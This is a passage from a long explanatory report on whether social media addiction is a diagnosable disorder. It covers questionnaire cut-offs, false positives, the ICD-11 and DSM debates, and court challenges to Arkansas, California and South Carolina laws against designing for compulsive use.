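| 3 or more on at least four | 15.0% | 11.0% |

In the British sample, either 4 or 86 people count as addicted, depending on the rule. Cheng and colleagues prefer the loosest rule because it agreed best with a high-risk group identified by a statistical method. But that method used the same questionnaire answers, so the agreement doesn't show that a clinician would diagnose the group's members. Griffiths, whose theory the scale follows, told Live Science that a person must meet all six of his criteria to be addicted.

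A cut-off can even determine in advance what share of people are classed as high. *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents* used a different scale in Omani schools. It had no accepted threshold, so it defined its "high" group as pupils scoring at or above the 75th percentile of its own sample. This method puts about a quarter of any sample in the high group, even if nobody in it has a problem. The paper cautions that the label is not a diagnosis.

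### Why most people a test flags may be healthy

An agreed cut-off would still produce many false alarms if the condition were rare. Imagine that 2% of people truly have it. A questionnaire flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 1,000 people, the results are:

| | True cases | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
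| Cleared | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 people flagged, or 16%, are true cases. If the true prevalence were 10%, the same questionnaire would flag 180 people, and half of them would be true cases.

A clinic can tolerate these false positives because everyone flagged is interviewed, and the interviewer can send the 98 healthy people home. A survey that counts everyone flagged as a case is misleading, because it reports a true rate of 2% as 11.6%. By coincidence, van den Eijnden's second survey also reported a rate of 11.6%. The true rate there could have been much lower or about the same. The survey can't show which, because her team tested each question against the scale's own cut-off and not against clinical interviews.

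Someone who knows the error rates can correct the total without knowing which individuals were misclassified:

true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.116 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.02, as it should. But the result is very sensitive to the specificity. With the same 11.6% flagged, the true prevalence would be 0.8% if the specificity were 89%, and 4.4% if it were 92%. To measure specificity that closely, researchers need a reliable way to tell who has the condition. Petry and colleagues say that no gold standard exists for gaming disorder and that researchers usually use clinical interviews or whether people seek treatment instead.

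### Judging a patient and judging a product

The manuals are for professionals who can talk to the patient. *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter* describes the handbook that accompanies ICD-11 as a guide to diagnosis in clinical settings. Each main entry in the handbook has a section on the boundary between the disorder and normality. In Psychiatric News' *Addressing Problematic Social Media Use Requires Active Approach, Nuance* (2024), the Yale psychiatrist Marc Potenza advises colleagues to find out how much time patients spend online, what problems it causes and why they do it. A clinician can learn this way whether a student's grades fell because of an app, an illness or trouble at home, which usage logs don't show.

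A clinician can also treat a patient without deciding whether the app was badly designed, but a regulator has to decide that for a product with millions of users whom nobody will interview. A high rate of disorder would be a reason to examine the design. In the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *When the fun stops*, the psychiatrist Henrietta Bowden-Jones guesses that gaming disorder affects less than 1% of people, and says a higher rate would make her question the makeup of the games. But a high rate wouldn't prove that the design is at fault, because an app may attract people who were already lonely or depressed.

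To separate these explanations, a regulator needs to compare similar people using different versions of the product, ideally in a holdout experiment, which keeps a random group of users on another version. Suppose a feature raises the rate of disorder among 10 million users from 2.0% to 2.1%, causing 10,000 additional cases. A clinician treating one of the 210,000 patients couldn't tell whether the feature had caused that patient's disorder. The regulator doesn't need to know which cases the feature caused, as long as the experiment is large enough to detect the increase.

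With perfect diagnoses, an experiment would need about 315,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. With the questionnaire above, false alarms would reduce the measured difference to 0.08 percentage points, so each group would need about 2.5 million people.

A diagnosis also usually requires 12 months of symptoms, and a company may change its ranking formula many times in that period. At Instagram, eight weeks of tuning were enough to make one measured gain in visits undetectable. The diagnosis therefore can't show which version of the formula, if any, was responsible for the symptoms.

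## Why social media addiction has no agreed diagnosis

Researchers have studied heavy social media use for more than twenty years without agreeing on whether any of it is a mental disorder. Most of their arguments come from an earlier dispute over video games. The WHO made gaming disorder an official diagnosis in 2019, but researchers still dispute its validity, as Musetti, Floros and colleagues note in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (2025).

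### Symptoms that enthusiasts share

In November 2016, 26 scholars wrote to ask WHO to drop gaming disorder from the draft of ICD-11. *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder* (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017) argues that the criteria leaned too heavily on those for drug and gambling disorders. Healthy players also think about games a lot, play to cheer themselves up and lie to their parents about how long they play. If those habits count as symptoms, many people without real impairment will seem ill. The scholars also warned that a diagnosis for one kind of entertainment would open the way to diagnoses for sport, dancing and gardening.

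In *The Harmful Dysfunction Analysis applied to the concept of behavioral addiction*, Amendola, Hengartner and Wakefield repeat a list of proposed addictions for which psychologists have already written tests, including dance, tanning, Tinder and television series. They write that researchers usually propose a new addiction by rewriting the symptoms of drug addiction to fit an activity, turning them into a questionnaire and showing that high scorers tend to have traits that often accompany drug addiction.

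Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) used this method satirically in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*. They took four published questionnaires about Facebook and social media and changed the wording to "spending time with friends", which produced 37 statements such as "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends". They recruited through 11 British universities, and 807 people rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The questionnaire passed the usual checks. People who took it again four weeks later gave similar answers, and high scorers spent more time with friends and took more risks.

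Satchell's team then applied two common scoring rules. When the rule required a 3 or higher on more than half of the statements, 558 people, or 69%, were classified as addicted to their friends. When it required a 3 or higher on every statement, only 5 people were classified that way.

The satire exaggerates in one respect. A 3 on this questionnaire meant "neither agree nor disagree", so someone with no opinion on 19 statements counted as an addict, whereas a 3 on the Bergen scale for social media means that the experience does occur. But the answers also show a problem that doesn't depend on what a 3 means. Statements about thinking of friends and craving their company had an average rating of 3.34, while statements about damage to work, sleep or family averaged 2.37. The looser rule required only 19 statements, and 20 were of the first kind, so a person could qualify without reporting any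 damage.

In *Behavioural intentions to limit social media use among nursing students*, a study of 258 students in Saudi Arabia, the average score on the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale was 20.3, above the cut-off of 19 for "probable addiction".

Supporters of the gaming diagnosis answered that WHO had to consider the people who need help. Saunders (2017), in *Gaming disorder*, pointed out that clinics were opening in response to requests from individuals and families, and that gaming disorder shares many features with gambling disorder and drug addiction, including activity in similar areas of the brain. Rumpf and Achab, in *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, argued that clinical evidence and public health needs should decide the matter, and that the games industry had an interest in denying the problem. A trade association did use the critics' work, listing their doubts in a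 statement described in Health Policy Watch's *Video Gaming Industry Issues Attack On WHO’s Proposed Gaming Disorder Classification*. But the scholars who signed the 2016 letter said they had no industry funding, and their arguments could be sound even if they suited the industry.

*A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* (Van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues, 2018), the critics' reply, cited estimates that between 1.1% and 10.9% of players are highly engaged and healthy but may look much like problem players under the existing criteria. National surveys cited in *Gaming disorder* had put the disorder's rate among young people in some Western countries at 1% to 10%. The healthy group may therefore be about as large as the group counted as ill, and confusing the two would change the count substantially.

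WHO's final definition meets part of this objection, because every diagnosis requires impaired control as well as distress or impairment. Amendola and colleagues report that experts consulted by another team agreed that all of WHO's requirements were valid but endorsed only four of the DSM's nine criteria. Social media researchers can't rely on this endorsement, because their most common questionnaires follow the DSM or Griffiths's six components of addiction.

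### People who call themselves addicted

A researcher could ask people whether they are addicted instead of counting their symptoms. In 2025 Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood compared the two methods among American adults who use Instagram. They ran two studies, the first with 380 people (Nautilus, *You May Not Need to Slow Your Scroll*) and the two together with 1,204 (Particle News, *USC study finds many adults overstate Instagram addiction*). Eighteen percent at least partly agreed that they were addicted, and 5% strongly agreed, but only about 2% had symptoms consistent with a possible addiction. The symptoms included craving, withdrawal, loss of control and continued use despite serious consequences.

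Anderson and Wood think that most heavy use is a habit and that people call it an addiction partly because the media do. They counted 4,383 American news articles over three years that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit". The label may do some harm. Kuntz (2026) reports in *Engineered Addiction* that people who saw themselves as more addicted also felt less able to control their use. Anderson and Wood therefore want policymakers and journalists to use the word more selectively, according to Nature Asia (2025). That advice assumes that the label weakens people's sense of control, but losing control may instead lead people to call themselves addicted.

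The gap between 18% and 2% depends on the symptom list used to get the 2%, and critics doubt such lists. The participants were also adults, while most of the proposed laws concern children. Conversely, Nathan Carroll, a psychiatrist who has written a clinical guide to gaming disorder, told Live Science that many people with an addiction don't recognize it in themselves. A law that relied on users' complaints of addiction could count many people who only have a habit and miss some who have a serious problem.

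Symptom questionnaires also depend on what people are willing and able to report. Satchell and colleagues cite work by Davidson, Shaw and Ellis suggesting that scales of technology use measure aspects of mental health rather than what people do with their devices. Some respondents don't try to answer truthfully. The 2016 letter cites evidence that teasing and extreme answers have inflated estimates of gaming disorder. If 20 of 1,000 teenagers have a disorder and another 20 tick every box as a joke, the survey's estimate will be 4% instead of 2%. A stricter cut-off increases the share of false cases among the positive results, because the teenagers who are joking pass any cut-off while some of those with the disorder don't.

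Usage records would show whether someone who reports scrolling until 3 a.m. does so, and how often, but not whether that person had tried to stop.

### Cause, effect and coping

Even an accurate questionnaire, given once, can't show whether social media use or poor mental health came first. Dar Meshi, who studies the psychology of technology use at Michigan State University, wrote in *Nature* in 2026 that correlational studies dominate the field, his own included. Neuroscience News' *Is Social Media Addiction a Clinical Reality?* (2026) reprints parts of his commentary. The links between social media use and mental health were also small and inconsistent in a 2024 analysis of 143 studies with more than a million adolescents, cited by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes a diagnosis.

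Some results look much more alarming. Kuntz describes a 2025 study in which young people whose addictive use of social media or phones was high or increasing had two to three times the risk of suicidal thoughts and behavior. A ratio of that size can arise even if use does no harm at all. Imagine 1,000 teenagers, of whom 200 are depressed. Depression makes people turn to their phones, so 30% of the depressed teenagers become heavy users, compared with 10% of the others:

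| | Depressed | Not depressed | Share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| Other users | 140 | 720 | 16% |

In this example, heavy users are 2.6 times as likely to be depressed, even though their use caused none of the depression. The real study followed people over time, which makes a non-causal link less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because an early problem at home or school could lead to both heavier use and later suicidal thoughts.

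Van Rooij and colleagues mainly ask whether gaming is a way of coping with depression, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or something else. They suggest that clinicians treat the other condition first and see whether the gaming problem goes away. A separate diagnosis would add little if it does, but the case for one is stronger if the problem persists. Even then, the gaming may have started as a way of coping, because a habit can outlast the distress that started it.

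Researchers can also run the test in the other direction, by reducing use and seeing whether depression changes. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, payments reduced use without significantly changing depression or anxiety, but the participants were ordinary users, and the result could be different among people who can't stop. Studies that follow problematic users over time give what Amendola and colleagues call a confusing picture, with at most weak and inconsistent effects on an individual's anxiety, sleep or depression.

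A disorder can overlap with other conditions, and Van Rooij's team accepts that many recognized diagnoses occur together. Compulsive use could also be a disorder even if it never caused depression. WHO adopted its gaming diagnosis without firm causal evidence. Seven years later, most of the reviews in *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* still relied on studies that had questioned people only once. So weak causal evidence can't be the whole reason that gaming has a diagnosis and social media doesn't.

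### Whether something in the user has stopped working

Jerome Wakefield, one of Amendola's coauthors, has spent decades developing the harmful dysfunction analysis, a test of what makes a condition a disorder. Under this test, a psychological mechanism must fail to perform the function it evolved for, and the failure must harm the person by the standards of the surrounding culture. The DSM's definition of a mental disorder also refers to an underlying dysfunction, but a person can meet five of its nine criteria for gaming disorder without anyone establishing a dysfunction.

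An influencer who can't resist checking her phone but sleeps well, works and has close friends may have a dysfunction without harm. A teenager who gains weight because he spends his evenings on the sofa with his phone has suffered harm but may have no dysfunction. Neither has a disorder, because a disorder requires both. A person who scrolls to dull the pain of a bereavement may also be reacting normally, even if the scrolling makes things worse.

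To try the test on social media, Amendola and colleagues used a 2018 survey of 7,510 Swiss pupils, of whom 5,715 had answered every relevant question. The pupils had completed the nine-question test by van den Eijnden's team. Amendola and colleagues sorted the questions as follows:

- Dysfunction: being unable to think of anything else, feeling bad when unable to use social media, and trying to cut down but failing.
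- Harm: neglecting hobbies or other activities, regularly having arguments about social media, and having a serious conflict with family over it.
- Neither: wanting ever more time, lying about use, and using social media to escape bad feelings.

They then compared a weaker and a stronger version of the test with two rules borrowed from the DSM:

| Rule | Pupils counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug rule: at least two of seven symptoms | 1,897 | 33.2% |
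| Weaker test: at least one dysfunction and one harm | 1,269 | 22.2% |
| Gaming rule: at least five of nine symptoms | 517 | 9.0% |
| Stronger test: at least two dysfunctions and two harms | 242 | 4.2% |

If social media addiction were like drug addiction, a researcher would use the drug rule, which classifies a third of pupils as ill. A Hungarian sample gave a similar range, from 5.4% to 36.8%.

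We can apply the test to Ana and Ben, the invented players who each qualified under only one manual, by imagining that their symptoms involve social media instead of games. Ana is preoccupied with it and irritable without it, but she still does her work and sees her friends. She fails both versions because she has two signs of dysfunction but no harm. Ben can't cut down, has given up his hobbies and has trouble at work. He passes the weaker version but fails the stronger one because he has only one sign of dysfunction. His failure is awkward for the stronger version because he meets the ICD-11 definition, which Amendola and colleagues expect to agree substantially with theirs.

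Pupils who met the stronger test scored 0.83 standard deviations higher than other pupils on a list of complaints such as headaches, low mood and poor sleep, compared with 0.52 for those who met the weaker test. But almost any stricter rule would select pupils with more problems, so a better comparison is between pupils on whom two strict rules disagree. Of these pupils, 302 met the gaming rule but not the stronger test, and 27 met the stronger test but not the gaming rule. If the 302 were healthy enthusiasts, they should have had fewer complaints than the 27. Amendola and colleagues found no significant difference, and the 302 had slightly more complaints. With only 27 pupils in one group, the comparison could easily miss a real difference, but it provides no evidence that the stronger test separates illness from enthusiasm better than a simple count.

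No agreed biological marker exists for this kind of dysfunction, so the researchers had to infer it from a questionnaire that other people had written for another purpose, which is part of the difficulty. They acknowledge that dysfunction and harm are fuzzy concepts and that others could sort the questions differently. A pupil who feels bad without social media may be missing friends, and whether a family has serious conflicts over a phone depends partly on the parents.

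### What a place in the manuals would change

In the United States, a diagnosis allows clinicians to bill insurers, and federal law requires health plans to cover mental health and addiction care on terms similar to those for other medical care. The Cato Institute expects a social media diagnosis to expand a treatment industry that already sells retreats and counseling, and to encourage lawsuits and regulation. It argues that the DSM has repeatedly broadened its definitions, including those for autism and ADHD, and that paying doctors for each diagnosis encourages them to apply those definitions widely.

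Supporters see the same consequences as benefits, because patients could get treatment and have it paid for. Van Rooij's team replies that people can get help without a diagnosis. Families see therapists without having a "family disorder", and services exist for the bereaved and for victims of sexual assault. That is true of services with their own funding, but it is less help to a patient whose insurer pays only for diagnosed conditions.

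In the United States, the American Psychiatric Association decides whether to recognize social media addiction as a disorder. According to Meshi, its criteria for a new addictive disorder include real harm from the behavior, a link to an underlying biological process, and benefits of naming the disorder that outweigh drawbacks such as stigma. In 2013 the association treated social media as part of general internet addiction, which didn't qualify. Researchers have since found differences in the reward-related brain regions of people who use social media excessively. But a correlation can't show whether heavy use caused these differences or whether people who already had them were more likely to become heavy users.

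The American Psychiatric Association is working on the next DSM and published five papers on its future in January 2026 (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026). Besides diagnoses, the new manual will cover a patient's circumstances, biological markers and features that cut across disorders, according to Psychiatric Times' *A New and Improved DSM?* (2026). WBHM's *It’s the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reports that it will be an online document that is easier to update, with no strict timetable. The association could then add a new disorder without waiting for a whole new edition, and Psychiatric Times (2026) reported in June that the work will include new disorders. However, Meshi found no mention of social media or addictive behaviors in the January plans, even though the association's website has information for the public on "social media addiction".

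Experts disagree about how likely social media addiction is to be recognized as a disorder. Carroll told Live Science that there is "some good evidence" for it. Griffiths believes it exists but considers most of the research fairly low quality. He expects gaming disorder to be the only new behavioral addiction in the next DSM, and he thinks it makes little sense to recognize a disorder before anyone has shown that a treatment works.

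Without official criteria, researchers define social media addiction in different ways, and the resulting studies are too inconsistent to justify official criteria. Meshi expects formal recognition to help by giving researchers a common way to classify participants. But Van Rooij and colleagues say that after the DSM proposed criteria for gaming in 2013, researchers mostly tested those criteria on new groups of people and neglected the question of whether they were the right ones.

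ICD-11 includes a category, coded 6C5Y, for "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours". Marc Potenza, the Yale psychiatrist, told Kuntz that problematic social media use could potentially fall under it, and a 2020 review by Brand and colleagues, based on evidence and expert opinion, reached a similar view. A clinician can use the code to record a case and begin treatment. But the category has no criteria specific to social media, so two clinicians may use it for quite different patients, and their combined records would be a poor measure of how common problematic use is.

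### Acting on harm without a diagnosis

People on both sides of this dispute accept that some users are harmed. The Cato Institute says that some people "undoubtedly experience significant distress and functional impairment" related to their online habits. Petros Levounis, a former president of the American Psychiatric Association, told Kuntz that a small group may be addicted in the classic sense. Potenza thinks the label is debatable, but that the harm to some young users needs attention regardless. The two sides disagree about how many people are affected, how far the platforms are responsible, and whether the condition is a separate disorder.

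A regulator has to answer the first two of these questions but not the third, because a product can harm people whose minds work normally. If a feed made millions of teenagers lose an hour of sleep by appealing to ordinary impulses, the regulator would have a reason to act even if hardly any of them had a disorder.

Ordinary harms can also be easier to measure than a disorder because they are more common. An experiment needs about 315,000 people in each group to detect a rise in a disorder from 2.0% to 2.1%. If a feature instead raised the share of teenagers who regularly lose sleep from 20% to 21%, the same proportional increase, about 26,000 people in each group would be enough. The regulator would still need the experiment, since the doubts about cause and effect apply to lost sleep as much as to addiction.

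Product safety laws protect people who have no illness, which weakens the Cato Institute's objection that governments don't pass laws to protect children from habits. Its warning about expanding definitions is harder to dismiss. The manuals require serious distress or impairment, which keeps out trivial complaints, and a law that doesn't require a diagnosis loses that filter. It could restrict something most users enjoy because a few of them argue with their parents about it. Legislators would therefore have to set their own threshold, such as a certain amount of lost sleep on a certain number of nights, and decide what to do about users who were happy to stay up.

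A law's wording can also reopen the clinical dispute. A company accused under Arkansas's clause of practices that "evoke any addiction" could reply that neither manual recognizes an addiction to social media, a defense it couldn't use against a law about lost sleep.

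## Laws that forbid causing compulsive use

A legislature can forbid companies from causing compulsive use without regulating how they design feeds or ranking formulas. Arkansas, California and South Carolina have passed laws of roughly this kind, and NetChoice has challenged all three. It argues that the laws restrict free speech and that businesses can't tell from terms such as "compulsive usage" and "well-being" what they must avoid. Both arguments recur in most of the major challenges to such laws, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

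### What each law makes a company answer for

South Carolina's House Bill 3431, which took effect in February 2026, defines its central term, "compulsive usage," as persistent and repetitive use that "substantially limits" one or more major life activities, such as sleeping, eating, learning, concentrating or working. The state's governor and attorney general defend this wording in *Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (McMaster and Wilson, 2026).

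The definition doesn't require a diagnosis, so a company can't escape it by pointing out that neither manual recognizes social media addiction. Ben, the invented user who can't cut down and keeps arriving late for work, would probably meet it, but Ana, who has five symptoms and still does her work and sees her friends, would not. The definition also doesn't require loss of control, which ICD-11 requires for every diagnosis of gaming disorder. So a student who talks to friends until 2 a.m. every night and is too tired to learn the next day counts as a compulsive user, even if she could stop whenever she liked.

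Two other measures use similar definitions. Vermont's 2025 children's code covers repetitive use that materially disrupts a minor's major life activities. The Kids Online Safety Act, in the version that US senators introduced in 2025, covers persistent and repetitive use that significantly affects them. The laws differ more in what else someone must prove:

| Law | Forbidden result | Who must suffer it | State of mind or level of care |
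|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Act 901 | Developing or sustaining an addiction to the platform | Any user, adult or minor | The company knew, or should have known through reasonable care |
| Arkansas Act 900 | "Any addiction or compulsive behaviors" | A minor | None (strict liability) |
| California design code | Material detriment to health or well-being | A child | The company knew or had reason to know |
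| South Carolina HB 3431 | Compulsive usage, among other harms | Minors | The company failed to take reasonable care |
| Vermont's code | Compulsive use, among other harms | A minor | The result was reasonably foreseeable |
| Kids Online Safety Act (2025 Senate bill) | Patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage, among other harms | Minors | The company failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm |

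Arkansas and South Carolina use "reasonable care" for different purposes. In Arkansas's Act 901, it determines what a company should have known. Once a company should have known that a feature causes addiction, it must not use the feature, whatever precautions it takes. South Carolina requires the company to take reasonable care, so a company that took sensible precautions has complied even if some minors still use its service compulsively.

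A company that misjudges what these laws forbid can face large penalties. California can collect up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost up to $250 million. South Carolina allows triple damages, gives companies no right to correct a violation first, and can hold their officers and employees personally liable for "wanton or willful" violations, according to JD Supra's *South Carolina's New Age-Appropriate Code Design Act Signed into Law*.

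### When a law is void for vagueness

Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, courts can strike down a law as "void for vagueness" if it is too unclear. The Supreme Court's two main reasons are that people need a fair chance to know what a law forbids, and that officials can enforce an unclear law arbitrarily.

Judges tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in other laws, and more when the penalties are civil rather than criminal. They tolerate less when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure what it forbids will avoid saying things that are legal.

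In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and annoy passers-by. Different things annoy different people, so a group could not tell beforehand whether it was breaking the law, even though everyone knows what "annoying" means. The Court distinguished this from an imprecise standard that people can still understand and follow, and concluded that the ordinance specified no standard of conduct at all.

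The Arkansas and California rulings both concern preliminary injunctions, which block a law while a lawsuit continues. The judges decided only whether NetChoice was likely to win. NetChoice also brought "facial" challenges, which are harder to win because they contest a law as a whole rather than its use against a particular company.

### Arkansas's ban on causing addiction

Act 901 barred platforms from using any "design, algorithm, or feature" that they knew or should have known causes a user to buy a controlled substance, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas blocked that provision in December 2025 (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025).

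Judge Timothy Brooks wrote that the law was vague mainly because it gave platforms no standard of conduct to follow, not because of the results it forbade. Whether a company had broken the law depended on how sensitive "some unspecified user" was, and on what a judge or jury later decided the company should have known about that user. He compared this with the sidewalk ordinance.

A made-up calculation shows how much the reference to a single user matters. Suppose a feature has a one-in-a-million chance of addicting each person who uses it. On a platform with 3,000 users in Arkansas, the chance that it addicts at least one of them is about 0.3%. On a platform with 3 million users, the chance for the same feature is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000, or about 95%, so the larger company can be almost certain that the feature is addicting someone.

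Arkansas replied that companies were liable only for what they knew. Brooks answered that "should have known" is a negligence test, which does little to reduce vagueness when a law affects speech. A neighboring clause penalized platforms for "knowingly and willfully" connecting minors with content that promotes suicide. Brooks found that clause probably clear enough, because it concerned specific content and didn't require companies to predict how users would react, but he still thought it probably violated the First Amendment.

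The ban on causing addiction failed on free speech grounds too. Brooks assumed that it was neutral about the content of posts, but found that it still burdened substantially more speech than necessary, because it would have denied everyone an algorithm that was addictive for only a few. He added that knowing some habitual users were addicted wouldn't solve this problem, because a company might still want to offer the algorithm to everyone else.

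Brooks thought that Arkansas could probably forbid endless scrolling and autoplay, since users could still reach the same posts by clicking. He found likes and ranking algorithms harder. Like slot machines, they provide what psychologists call intermittent variable rewards, meaning a user can't tell how many times they will have to check the app before something good appears, or how good it will be. But Brooks pointed out that even a feed in date order can do this, because some of a friend's posts are more interesting than others. A law against whatever causes addiction could therefore cover a feed that has no engagement objective.

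In a footnote, Brooks addressed the optimization target more directly. He suggested that a state might be able to forbid algorithms that rely purely or mainly on tracking users' time, such as TikTok's, with little burden on moderate users, who could find the same material by following people or topics. He didn't discuss how the state would define such an algorithm.

### Strict liability for "practices to evoke" addiction

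Arkansas's Act 900, passed alongside Act 901, forbids "practices to evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors. Its examples include notifications, recommended content, an artificial sense of accomplishment and bots that appear human. A violation is a strict liability offense, so the state doesn't have to prove intent, knowledge or carelessness. The civil penalty is $10,000 per violation, and criminal penalties are possible.

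Arkansas argued that "practices to evoke" addiction, as used in the clause, are practices whose purpose is to cause it. NetChoice answered in its *Reply in Support of Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that "evoke" means "cause", and that a purpose requirement would contradict the explicit reference to strict liability. It also noted that legislators had written states of mind into Act 901 when they wanted to require them.

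Arkansas's reading is grammatical, since "practices to evoke" addiction can mean practices adopted in order to evoke it, but it is hard to reconcile with strict liability. Kleinberg and colleagues model a company that maximizes time spent because it wrongly takes time as a sign that users are happy. That company would be liable under NetChoice's reading but not under Arkansas's.

The state and NetChoice also disagreed about the word "any". The state said it meant only addiction to social media, but NetChoice replied that the text has no such limit. If NetChoice is right, a platform could be liable when recommended videos of clothes make a teenager shop compulsively.

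The act also imposes a duty to audit quarterly and a duty to be "consistent with contemporary understanding of addiction". Contemporary understanding provides little guidance because published scoring rules differ widely on who counts as addicted. Quarterly audits also fit poorly with diagnoses that usually require 12 months of symptoms.

In April 2026 the court blocked Act 900's ban on evoking addiction as too vague. The December reasoning applies even more strongly to this ban. Act 901 excused a company that couldn't have known about the harm, but under Act 900 a company that had taken every precaution could still be liable for one teenager's reaction. NetChoice was still arguing in court against Arkansas's social media laws in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026).

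### California's design code

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act covers online businesses that children are likely to use. A lower court blocked the whole act, but an appeals court lifted most of the injunction on March 12, 2026 (Reuters, *US appeals court voids most of injunction*, 2026).

The reasons for lifting it had little to do with whether the law was clear. NetChoice had argued that the whole act regulates speech because a business must examine its content to find out whether the law applies to it. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. A business can fall under the act because many children use it, which it can learn from audience data. A ride-hailing or payment app might be covered whatever its content. NetChoice had to show how the law would affect this whole range of businesses, but it had concentrated on those that publish content.

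The judges also lifted the block on a requirement to estimate children's ages. They sent that requirement back to the lower court for further study without declaring it constitutional. A company can avoid estimating ages by giving all its users the privacy protections meant for children.

The restrictions on using children's data and on "dark patterns" (roughly, interfaces that manipulate people's choices) remained blocked. One data clause forbids a business from using a child's personal information if it knows or has reason to know that the use is "materially detrimental" to the child's mental or physical health or well-being. The clause on dark patterns contains almost the same test.

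California offered clear examples of detriment, such as using data to connect a child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. The Ninth Circuit considered these extreme and asked about lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. The act doesn't specify which of these count or how serious they must be. The clauses also refer to "a child", so a product with millions of young users could become illegal because of one child's reaction. As in Arkansas, the judges found that a knowledge requirement didn't help, because a company can't know it is causing material detriment if nobody can tell what the term means.

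Several of the data clauses make an exception for uses in "the best interests of children". California pointed out that family courts apply a "best interests" test every day. The judges replied that a family court examines the circumstances of one child, while a company would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its product.

### The states' reply that all law has hard cases

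McMaster and Wilson argue that judges have never required perfect clarity, even from laws that affect speech. They quote a 1913 decision in which the Supreme Court observed that the law is full of cases where "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. They write that NetChoice's objections to South Carolina's definition consist of questions about where to draw lines, such as how much use is "persistent". Hard cases at the edge of a definition don't make it void if most cases are clear.

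Some of their evidence is weak. They note that "persistent" and "repetitive" each appear dozens of times in South Carolina's laws, and that the DSM uses "severe" more than 1,000 times. But a word can be clear in one setting and unclear in another, as "best interests" is. A clinician can examine a patient to judge whether a depression is severe. "Substantially limits" raises the same problem. It is familiar from disability law, but courts there usually consider how a condition affects a particular person.

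A law can be too vague even if some cases clearly fall under it. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance in *Coates* even though a gang that shouts insults at everyone who walks by is plainly annoying. A clear case of harm also doesn't establish which conduct the law forbids. Everyone may agree that a boy who sleeps three hours a night because of an app is using it compulsively, but disagree about which features the company should have removed.

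The reply is strongest on reasonable care. Negligence law expects manufacturers to guard against injuries to customers they have never met, and nobody considers it void merely because juries decide what care was reasonable. South Carolina, unlike Arkansas, lets a company cite its precautions as a defense. McMaster and Wilson add that the companies' own codes of ethics already call for such care. They also cite an expert's review of research linking endless scrolling, autoplay and gamification to compulsive use, which would give companies some idea of where to start.

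The state also distinguishes its law from California's by its use of the plural "minors", which it reads as meaning minors as a group, including older teenagers, rather than the most sensitive child imaginable. This reading comes from cases about material "harmful to minors", in which judges asked whether the material would affect "a legitimate minority of normal, older adolescents". That test excludes highly unusual reactions, but a company still wouldn't know whether the minority had to be 1% or 20% of its teenage users.

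South Carolina's law carries no criminal penalties, while both Arkansas acts allow them. That helps South Carolina, but it may not be enough, because the penalties in California's law are also civil and the Ninth Circuit still found its clauses too vague.

NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the South Carolina duty as a duty of care over the speech that websites distribute. If a judge accepts this description, the judge will apply the stricter test for laws that affect speech, and comparisons with ordinary product safety will be less persuasive. McMaster and Wilson argue that the law mostly regulates conduct.

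### What better drafting could fix

Legislators could replace "should have known" with a requirement of actual knowledge. This would protect a company from a jury's hindsight, but only if the law also specified what the company had to know. The change could also discourage research. A company that ran a holdout experiment and found that a feature added 10,000 cases of compulsive use would be liable if it kept the feature. A competitor that never ran the experiment could truthfully say it didn't know.

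An impairment test like South Carolina's would answer part of the Ninth Circuit's objection, because hurt feelings alone wouldn't qualify and lost sleep would qualify only if it were persistent and substantial. The test would also separate people who are harmed from enthusiasts better than "any addiction" does. But it wouldn't answer Brooks's main complaint that companies couldn't tell what to do, and a company couldn't easily measure the impairment from its usage records.

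A law could deal with the single sensitive user by setting a population threshold. Suppose 5% of minors meet South Carolina's definition of compulsive usage, and a law forbids any feature that raises this share by more than one percentage point in a randomized experiment. One child's unusual reaction would no longer matter, and the company would have a standard of conduct to follow, because it could test a feature on a small group before giving it to everyone.

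An experiment with about 8,200 minors in each group would usually detect a rise from 5% to 6%, but the margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points either way. A measured rise of one point could therefore mean a true rise of anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 points. To reduce the margin to 0.2 points, the company would need about 100,000 minors in each group. To apply the threshold, the law would have to specify how certain the result must be and how long the experiment must last for persistent use to show up.

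A company could also stay under the limit by adding ten features that each raised compulsive use by 0.9 points, for a total of nine points. To prevent this, the law would have to compare the whole product with a fixed earlier version, or with a version that lacked all ten features.

Even a well-drafted threshold might not overcome the free speech objection. Brooks objected to denying an algorithm to all users just because it might addict a subset of them, "no matter how small". A threshold would exclude very small subsets, but a feed that 6% of minors use compulsively still serves the other 94%. He suggested that requiring users to opt in to addictive features would burden speech less. South Carolina's law already partly does this by requiring tools for turning off certain features and making the protective settings the default for accounts that a company knows belong to minors.

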